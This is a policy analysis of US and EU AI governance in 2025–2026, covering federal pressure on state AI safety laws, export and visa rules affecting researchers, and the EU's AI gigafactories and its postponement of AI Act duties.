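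The ban on publishing was narrower than some accounts suggest. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a pause in public model reports while officials carried out the June 2026 executive order, which relies on classified hacking tests. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several that came out afterwards, among them work on Chinese models from Z.ai and advice on incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's limits (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)). In November the centre published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, and invited comments until February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

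Recent public evidence on American models is missing. The last assessments of them on NIST's list are joint tests by the American and British institutes from before the change of 2025. A hospital choosing a model can therefore read the US government's findings about Chinese products but not about the American ones it is more likely to buy. The assessments of Chinese models are useful for export-control policy, because they help officials judge how far the controls are holding China back.

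Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House, demanded to know the reasons for the removals and the ban. One of the few public findings Khanna could quote, that a Chinese model called Kimi K3 had weak safeguards, came from the centre's work with the British institute.

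The centre was easy to reshape because no law establishes it. One Commerce Secretary set it up and a later one could rename it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself require the White House to let it publish. As the CHIPS Act showed, Congress can also authorise money without providing it.

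### When sharing an idea counts as an export

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under American regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply when the recipient is a permanent resident or refugee.

On its own, this would make much of American science impossible, so the regulations exclude fundamental research. The exclusion covers knowledge from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. It follows a 1985 directive in which President Reagan decided that the government should either classify dangerous research or leave it unrestricted.

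Suppose a university team with a Chinese doctoral student designs an AI chip and plans to publish the design. The exclusion applies, so the student can work on all of it. Then a chip company offers the team its unreleased design files, on condition that they stay secret. The exclusion does not cover those files, because they did not arise from the team's research and nobody will publish them. If they are on the control list, the university needs a licence before the student may see them. The exclusion covers only knowledge, so the team would also need a licence to send a rack of Nvidia's chips to a partner in Shanghai, whatever it planned to publish.

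In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for giving Chinese and Iranian students access to Air Force drone research. Roth broke the separate rules on arms exports, which treat foreign students in a similar way. BIS has been more lenient on AI chips. It wrote the China rules of 2022 and 2023 so that they did not apply to sharing technology inside the United States, although older controls on chip technology still did.

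Safety researchers who keep a dangerous finding secret may bring it under export law, because the exclusion depends on the intention to publish. For example, a team that discovers how to get a model to help design a pathogen may responsibly decide not to publish the method. If the method involves technology on the control list, sharing it with a French colleague at the same university could then require a licence. The team would not have needed one if it had recklessly published the method. No known prosecution has involved this issue, and much of what safety researchers find is probably not on the list, but a university lawyer who is unsure will tend to advise against sharing.

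### Visas and the movement of researchers

Visa rules affect the same people more directly. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions, the usual route for skilled foreign employees, for workers outside the United States. The charge was to last a year unless he extended it. It did not apply to foreign students already in the country who changed status there, and many visiting researchers come on other visas. Universities are exempt from the yearly limit on H-1B visas but still had to pay the charge, which was about one and a half times the yearly salary of a new postdoctoral researcher. A company that pays its AI researchers millions could afford it much more easily than a university.

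The evidence that researchers are leaving is mixed, and much of it measures intentions. In a *Nature* poll of March 2025, three-quarters of more than 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the United States, but people worried about the cuts were more likely to answer. Job applications are better evidence, and American scientists submitted 32% more applications for jobs abroad through *Nature*'s careers site in early 2025 than a year before. The Institute of International Education found that 17% fewer new foreign students enrolled in American universities that autumn. Counts of departures don't include students who never arrive, so the loss may show up only years later, when laboratories look for staff.

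For AI, by contrast, the best figure shows few departures. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025, despite the export controls and several years of suspicion. The suspicion did do harm elsewhere in science. Yu Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. China was also offering generous posts in those years, so the campaign can't explain the whole rise.

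European governments saw an opportunity to recruit researchers from abroad. In May 2025 the European Commission promised €500 million over three years under the slogan "Choose Europe", and the European Research Council raised the extra start-up money for grant winners who move to the EU from €1 million to €2 million. Aix-Marseille University received about 300 applications for some 20 places in its programme for American scientists. In Britain, a £54 million fund was meant to bring in 60 to 80 researchers. A five-year Global Talent visa costs almost £6,000 including the health surcharge, so part of that money goes back to the government.

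These sums are small compared with the American ones. Choose Europe is about €170 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the House bill would cut from NSF's budget in 2027. The money may still matter for AI safety, where a few dozen senior people can make a difference, and researchers who move also gain the AI Act's exemption for models built solely for research. But for specialists in the most advanced models, Europe competes more with American companies, which offer both chips and high salaries, than with NSF.

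## 2025 and 2026: US federal money and state AI safety laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so California, New York and other states have written their own. Republican leaders in Washington want one light national rule instead, and in 2025 they twice tried to use broadband grants to restrain state regulation. Under both plans, a state's eligibility for a subsidy that had little to do with AI would have depended on its AI laws.

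### The freeze that the Senate struck out

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But every part of such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not.

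Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on money. States would have had to suspend their AI laws to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion scheme from 2021 that brings fast internet to places without it. After objections, Cruz narrowed the condition to $500 million of new money for AI infrastructure. Split evenly, that would have been $10 million per state, or $1 million for each year of the freeze. Democrats warned that the wording could still put the older BEAD grants at risk.

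Many state Republicans also disliked the freeze. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then turned against it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates support for state AI laws, because Cruz and others voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

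### Executive Order 14365

President Trump took up the idea on 11 December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, which appeared in the *Federal Register* as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law, Trump told several agencies to find ways to pressure the states.

| Instruction | Due | What followed |
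|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force that only challenges state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Memo of 9 January set it up; the department sued over Colorado's act |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department: deny leftover BEAD money to the states on that list | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline; a notice in September left the question open |
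| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft for comment on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers: draft a national law for Congress | No date | Four-page framework on 20 March |

The broadband condition covers only "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid for building networks. A lot remains because in June 2025 the administration made states favour the cheapest technology over fibre. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) puts the remainder at about $21 billion, an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, although the real shares vary widely. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce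 Department agency, runs the programme.

Trump also told every agency to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could meet these conditions by promising not to enforce it during the grant period.

This is conversion in Howlett and Rayner's sense, since Trump used a broadband programme to pursue a goal in AI policy. Officials had already given BEAD extra purposes under Biden, when NTIA required fair labour practices and climate resilience. The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* lists the need for those requirements among the issues before Congress.

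The AI condition is legally weaker than conditions that Congress writes itself. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol, but it required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD, and the Senate had just removed a similar condition. States had also spent years planning their broadband projects before the order. Trump's lawyers seem to have expected these objections. The order requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, and it applies the condition only as far as federal law allows.

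### Has any state lost money?

No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law. Commerce first had to name the offending laws, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had published neither the list nor the broadband rule. In June the White House gave no sign that it had withheld money from anyone, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In September the consultancy Stateside wrote in *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) that it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the condition.

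Every state has had to wait for the leftover money, whatever its AI laws. NTIA promised that guidance would come in the summer of 2026. On 3 September it offered some of the money for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and the next day it said that guidance on other uses would not come soon (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, three Democratic senators, two Republicans and an independent were still pressing for that guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Officials also disagreed about what the money should buy, such as better emergency call centres, so the AI condition cannot explain the whole delay.

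Trump's threat to withhold federal money could deter state legislators without being carried out if they expected to lose the money, but few seem to have expected that. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. In Illinois, legislators of both parties passed a law on advanced AI almost unanimously, and its sponsor dismissed Trump's threat. Some states may still have written milder bills than they otherwise would have.

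California faced a firmer threat over a different condition. To receive its $1.42 billion BEAD construction grant, the state had to accept that it could not enforce its own internet regulations for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Over that period, the grant comes to about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.03% of a state budget of more than $300 billion. The state still found the money hard to refuse, because it needed it for particular homes that had no fast connection. California accepted the grant in November but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone, as Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. Commerce could write an AI condition into a grant contract in the same way, but it would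 face the same dispute over whether the condition is lawful.

### Utah: a memo of one sentence

The White House had more success by talking to Republican legislators directly. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, HB 286. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it applied to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the threshold that Biden's 2023 order had used. Its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year:

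- publish a safety plan;
- publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors were likely to reach;
- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

Employees who reported dangers would have gained a right to sue.

On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda. It gave no legal reason and did not mention broadband money. Trump's order had told his advisers to leave state child safety laws out of their proposal for a national rule, but the White House opposed the whole bill, including the child protection plans.

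The legislative record shows that the bill never left the state House, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the Senate. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed it by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January. The full House then "circled" the bill, meaning that members postponed debate. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places this a few days after the memo, but the bill tracker PRIA, in *Utah H.B. 286*, dates it to 5 February, a week before the memo. PRIA also shows the House killing the bill on 6 March.

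If the tracker is right, the memo cannot have caused the first delay. Private pressure might have. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reports that White House officials had urged Fiefia to drop the bill in several conversations over the preceding weeks. The memo may then have kept the House from taking the bill up again in the month that remained. Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, blamed the memo outright in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The Speaker of the Utah House said that he understood the administration's concerns and that members would keep studying the bill. The bill had passed its committee unanimously before it stopped amid this pressure, which is good evidence that the pressure mattered. It is weaker evidence that the bill would otherwise have become law, since neither chamber had yet voted on it.

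The same Axios report describes a similar outcome in Florida. The state Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the Speaker of the Florida House refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view. In both states, party loyalty influenced the leaders who decide which bills reach a vote. Voters may not have shared those leaders' caution. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the contest was not only about AI. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

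### Colorado: a law in trouble before the lawsuits

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump criticised by name in the order. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Trump claimed this could force AI models to give false answers.

In the spring of 2026, Colorado faced lawsuits over its AI act from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

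Colorado had been trying to change the act since its beginning, so the change was not simply a surrender to Washington. Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Local technology companies lobbied against it. In August 2025, months before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and the approaching date forced a decision. The lawsuits probably strengthened those who wanted a weaker law, since a state that expects to lose in court has less reason to defend its text, but they do not explain why the state wanted to change the law in the first place. The broadband condition probably mattered even less, because Commerce had not listed any laws.

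The FTC's draft statement of July 2026 still singled out the Colorado law that the state had replaced weeks earlier (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In the draft, the FTC argued that federal consumer protection law overrides such a law where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

### Public computing beside safety duties

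California and New York both support AI and impose duties on its developers, as the EU promised to do in 2020. They do so on a smaller scale and make less effort to connect the support with the duties.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, combines AI safety rules with plans for public research computing. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have had to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law also sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. State Senator Scott Wiener had included the same idea in a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

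SB 53's duties took effect, but the law provided no money for the cluster. Its computing section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates funds for it, and it is unclear whether the legislature has since done so. The science half of the CHIPS and Science Act likewise promised support that a separate law had to fund.

New York funded its AI computing cluster before it passed an AI safety law, and did so in separate legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature set up Empire AI in the 2024 state budget, with up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from universities and private donors. The consortium runs its machines at the University at Buffalo for researchers from New York's public and private universities. Hochul negotiated changes to the safety law, the RAISE Act, that brought it closer to California's law, and signed it in December 2025, little more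 than a week after Trump's order. The act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Neither state's cluster creates the conflict that the EU's threshold may create for a laboratory with a large public grant. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% use would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, and no university laboratory has half a billion dollars of revenue from AI. The clusters support academics while the safety laws regulate a few companies, so the two policies hardly affect each other. This is weak consistency in Rogge and Reichardt's terms. The states could achieve strong consistency by reserving part of the computing for people who check the companies' safety work. Illinois now has a use for such capacity, because its law requires an independent auditor to review whether developers follow their own policies.

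Trump's order directs his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on AI computing and data centres, but makes no such exception for disclosure duties. If Congress followed the advisers' proposal, California could keep its plan for a computing cluster but lose the safety rules that legislators passed with it. The exception does not apply to the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, though it would be odd for the department to list a law that only subsidises computing.

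California has the most to lose from any federal action because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single rule is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

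Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, made a better argument in a debate on 1 December 2026, which Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Large firms can hire lawyers to handle these differences, but small ones may leave a state.

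Fiefia answered that states act because Congress has not, and that they can test different approaches for Congress to copy. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This is a significant concession, because his own bill's safety plans mainly address catastrophic risk. Alan Butler of EPIC accepted that a strong federal law could set a common standard, but he wanted Congress to match the best state protections and let courts settle cases where a company cannot obey both state and federal law.

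The strength of each side's argument depends on the kind of law. A national rule would help most with chatbots, hiring tools and age checks, where many states regulate thousands of firms in different ways. Differences between state laws are much less of a burden for developers of the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The heaviest duties apply to companies that can easily afford them, and a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will usually satisfy all three states. Removing these laws would leave a gap, because the federal safety commitments that leading companies signed in September 2026 are voluntary.

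### A ceiling or a floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have produced both of the main federal proposals of 2026. In June they released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years, a period Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI" in the December debate. The draft drew harsh criticism from both parties. The critics included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who warned that companies would use the freeze in court to attack many kinds of state measures.

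On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations and sets duties according to their size. The duties include public descriptions of each model, plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate those who use AI, enforce their general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

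In law, a ceiling is a federal rule that displaces stricter state rules. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9(b) into a floor, so states could set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. The table shows how a ceiling and a floor would each affect a new state law if the federal act required incident reports within seven days.

| A state wants to require | Bill of July 2026 | Trahan's floor |
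|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 3 days | No | Yes |
| Incident reports within 15 days | No | Federal limit applies instead |
| Stricter outside audits than the federal ones | No | Yes |
| Plans to protect children from chatbots | Yes | Yes |

A floor would protect a future version of HB 286, but it would give CCIA much less of what it wants, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state on each point. A floor could also be hard to apply. If a state allowed 15 days for reports but counted many more events as incidents, a court would have to decide whether to judge how protective the law was as a whole or part by part.

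Audits raise problems under either version. Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. In the December debate, Schruers said lawmakers must first decide what an audit measures and against which standard. NIST's testing work could supply such standards, so the usefulness of required audits depends partly on the research budgets that Congress and the White House were still disputing.

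None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then control the House, which makes it more likely to support federal rules that states can exceed than rules that they can't. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either a veto override or the signature of a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November.

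## 2025 and 2026: the EU funds computing centres and postpones parts of the AI Act

The EU already has a single AI law that applies in every member state, the kind of law American technology companies want from Congress. On 27 July 2026, amendments postponed the law's requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and lending. Three days later the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, computing centres far larger than any it now funds.

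The Commission presented both measures as help for European companies that trail their American and Chinese rivals, but the measures mostly help different companies. The postponement relieves firms that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, while the gigafactories are for firms that train large models. A developer with 100,000 chips, even older H100s, would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days. The duties above that threshold became enforceable on 2 August.

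### Who pays for seven gigafactories

The EU now has 19 AI factories, six more than in March 2025, and they offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the largest AI factory.

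ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), like most news reports, gave a minimum of 100,000 chips per site. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a think tank's summary of the tender documents, gives minimums of 75,000 for four sites and 100,000 for the other three. By the summary's figures, the seven sites would together have at least 600,000 chips, three times as many as xAI had in a single cluster in 2025.

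The announced total is 30 billion euros, including 10 billion of public money. The call allows up to 500 million euros of EU money per site in one category and up to 1 billion in another, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). If the four smaller sites receive the lower amount and the three larger ones the higher, the EU would pay 5 billion and the host countries, which must match that amount, another 5 billion.

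| Who pays | Planned amount | How firm it was in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | up to about €5 billion | about €1 billion committed |
| Host countries | up to about €5 billion | expected to match the EU's €1 billion |
| Private investors | at least €20 billion | depends on the bids |

Suppose a consortium spends 4 billion euros on chips, networking and cooling for one site. Under EuroHPC JU's pre-call guidance to governments, the host country can pay up to 17% of that, or 680 million. Because the country must at least match the EU's contribution, the EU can also pay no more than 680 million. Investors would cover the remaining 2.64 billion or more, plus the building, which the public contribution excludes. In return, the EU and the host country would receive a share of the site's computing time for five years.

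The consortium can ask for the public money up front or as regular payments for computing time, which include an allowance for its cost of capital. If that cost is 8% a year, 500 million euros up front is worth the same as about 125 million a year for five years, or 626 million in all. Either way, the EU and the host country act as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases are supposed to persuade investors to pay for the rest.

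However, most of the customer's money is not yet certain, because it is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which the member states have not agreed. Even with the national share, only about 2 billion of the 10 billion euros was firm when the call opened. The winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, so the regular payments would fall almost entirely in the new budget period. In Rogge and Reichardt's terms, the subsidy has a credibility problem, because investors must commit 20 billion euros before that budget is agreed.

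The plan is also small by the industry's standards. Its full 30 billion euros, about 34 billion dollars, would be less than 40% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026.

### Eighteen governments and seven sites

In June 2025 the Commission counted 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Eighteen member states have since signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. At most seven main sites will win, although a project can span several countries.

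The EU tried to keep this competition away from national politics, mainly for legal reasons. EU law bans most state aid, meaning selective help from a national government that distorts competition, unless the Commission approves it. The ban applies only if the decision to give the help is the government's own. EuroHPC's guidance therefore keeps governments out of the choice of winners, a principle it calls "non-imputability":

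- A government promises money before it knows which consortium will get it.
- It has no role in evaluating or selecting the bids.
- It should not discuss the content of a future bid with a particular consortium.
- It cannot limit its promise to projects located entirely in its own country, since that would give it some control over who receives the money.

The government has to pay only if a site in its territory wins. If none does, it may still buy computing time elsewhere.

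This arrangement avoids seven separate state-aid cases and reduces the risk that each government backs its national champion. But finance ministries must set aside hundreds of millions of euros for a project they cannot shape. It is also hard to keep payers and bidders separate, because public bodies may join consortia. The Spanish bid, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments alongside Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

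del Rio and Howlett expect conflicts between levels of government to end in bargaining. The gigafactory rules remove most of the bargaining over winners, but governments still control when they approve the money. The first deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. The EU moved it to 3 December, and then on 5 November extended it to 4 February 2027 for one of the call's two parts, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. At the end of November it gave bidders in the other part until 30 December to prepare. EuroHPC also told consortia that, for technical reasons, they would have to file their bids again.

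Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived when the deadline was first extended. That is weak evidence of low interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts often file late. The repeated delays are better evidence that national approval is slow. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that bureaucracy was still holding up the Czech Republic's gigafactory plans.

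The deadlines of the EU's pandemic recovery fund weakened another EU funding programme, because some governments had planned to use recovery money for it. Countries had to commit the recovery money by June and pay it out by August, which the German AI industry association called incompatible with such complex projects in a letter of March 2026 (KI Bundesverband, 2026). EuroHPC advised governments to amend their recovery plans early so that they could pay the money to EuroHPC itself. The call opened on 30 July, too late for a country that had not done this to use its recovery money.

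The Commission also wants many more private data centres. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would help triple the EU's data-centre market within five to seven years, a goal that would take "intrusive market engineering", according to Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026). When the Commission announced the plan in April 2025, it promised secure European cloud capacity for the most critical uses and simpler permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently. Local and national authorities issue those permits, so this proposal, too, depends on other levels of government. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the act.

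### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, and the package took effect on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started six days later.

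| Part of the AI Act | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
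| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and lets the Commission add safety rules for AI to the machinery law instead. For other products whose own laws already contain similar AI requirements, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission can exempt them from the duplicate parts of the act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus gave companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

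The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions such as police and border uses (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model therefore falls under one regulator instead of 27, while a hiring tool that a Spanish firm builds on the same model still falls under the Spanish authority.

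The sandboxes are the act's most direct link between support and regulation, so their new date matters. Under the old timetable, countries had to open them on the day the high-risk duties began, too late for any company that wanted to use them to prepare. Under the new one, a maker of hiring software gets at least four months to use one before its duties begin. This is a modest improvement, although the sandboxes open a year late.

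### Who gains from the delay

The best argument for delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn general duties, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, into requirements an engineer can test. A company that complied without them might have had to redo the work. Many countries were also slow to set up the authorities that supervise high-risk systems. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may come before the standards are ready.

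The delay is worse for companies that had prepared. By the Commission's highest estimate from 2021, a company that had paid for compliance by July 2026 competes for 16 more months with rivals that can sell the same product at an 8.5% lower price without earning less. The rivals' advantage can last longer, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. Other systems put on the market during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply.

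In 2020 the Commission argued that regulation increases trust and therefore sales. If so, the prepared companies should still do well, because they could attract cautious customers by advertising that they already meet the rules. If they win no extra business before December 2027, that would count against the argument, though not decisively, because buyers can hardly check a claim of compliance while the standards are missing.

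When the Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, said a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy would harm consumers, and gave the example of a person refused a loan by a biased model (Euronews (2025)). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side, arguing that the act regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the EU postponed the rules without fixing this.

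There seem to be no published figures on what individual companies spent preparing for August 2026, or on whether the delay changed their investment. The closest evidence is from interviews. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which called the EU's simplification drive too slow, too costly and too complicated. We can learn little about AI from these interviews, because the drive covers about a dozen packages in fields from energy to defence, and Politico's examples include a chemicals company. Researchers could use the method of the New York Fed's study of export controls and compare the share prices of companies with and without high-risk products around 19 November 2025, though many of the affected companies are too small to have listed shares.

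For eight months, companies knew that the Commission wanted a delay but not whether it would become law in time. Those that kept working towards the deadline lost money compared with those that waited. Through the expectations channel, this will probably make the new deadline less credible than the old one. On 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI asked for simpler rules and faster certification, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Hearing such requests a year before the duties begin gives companies a reason to wait again.

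### American chips for an independent Europe

The gigafactories are supposed to make Europe less dependent on the United States. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. A Commission report of June 2026 listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of them American, and warned that foreign governments might gain access to European data and that services might stop.

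But the gigafactories will run on American chips. In a joint trade statement of 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern, and the United States undertook to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place. Three months earlier, BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which treated some member states as partners and capped chip exports to the others. The joint statement contained no caps, but it kept the rule's main exchange, in which countries got easier access to chips if they adopted security standards.

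Even if the gigafactories' backers spent the entire 34 billion dollars on American chips, private data centres would have to buy another 6 billion dollars' worth to reach the promised 40 billion. The Commission has no power to make them do so. Any new rules against leakage would also depend on the national authorities that license exports.

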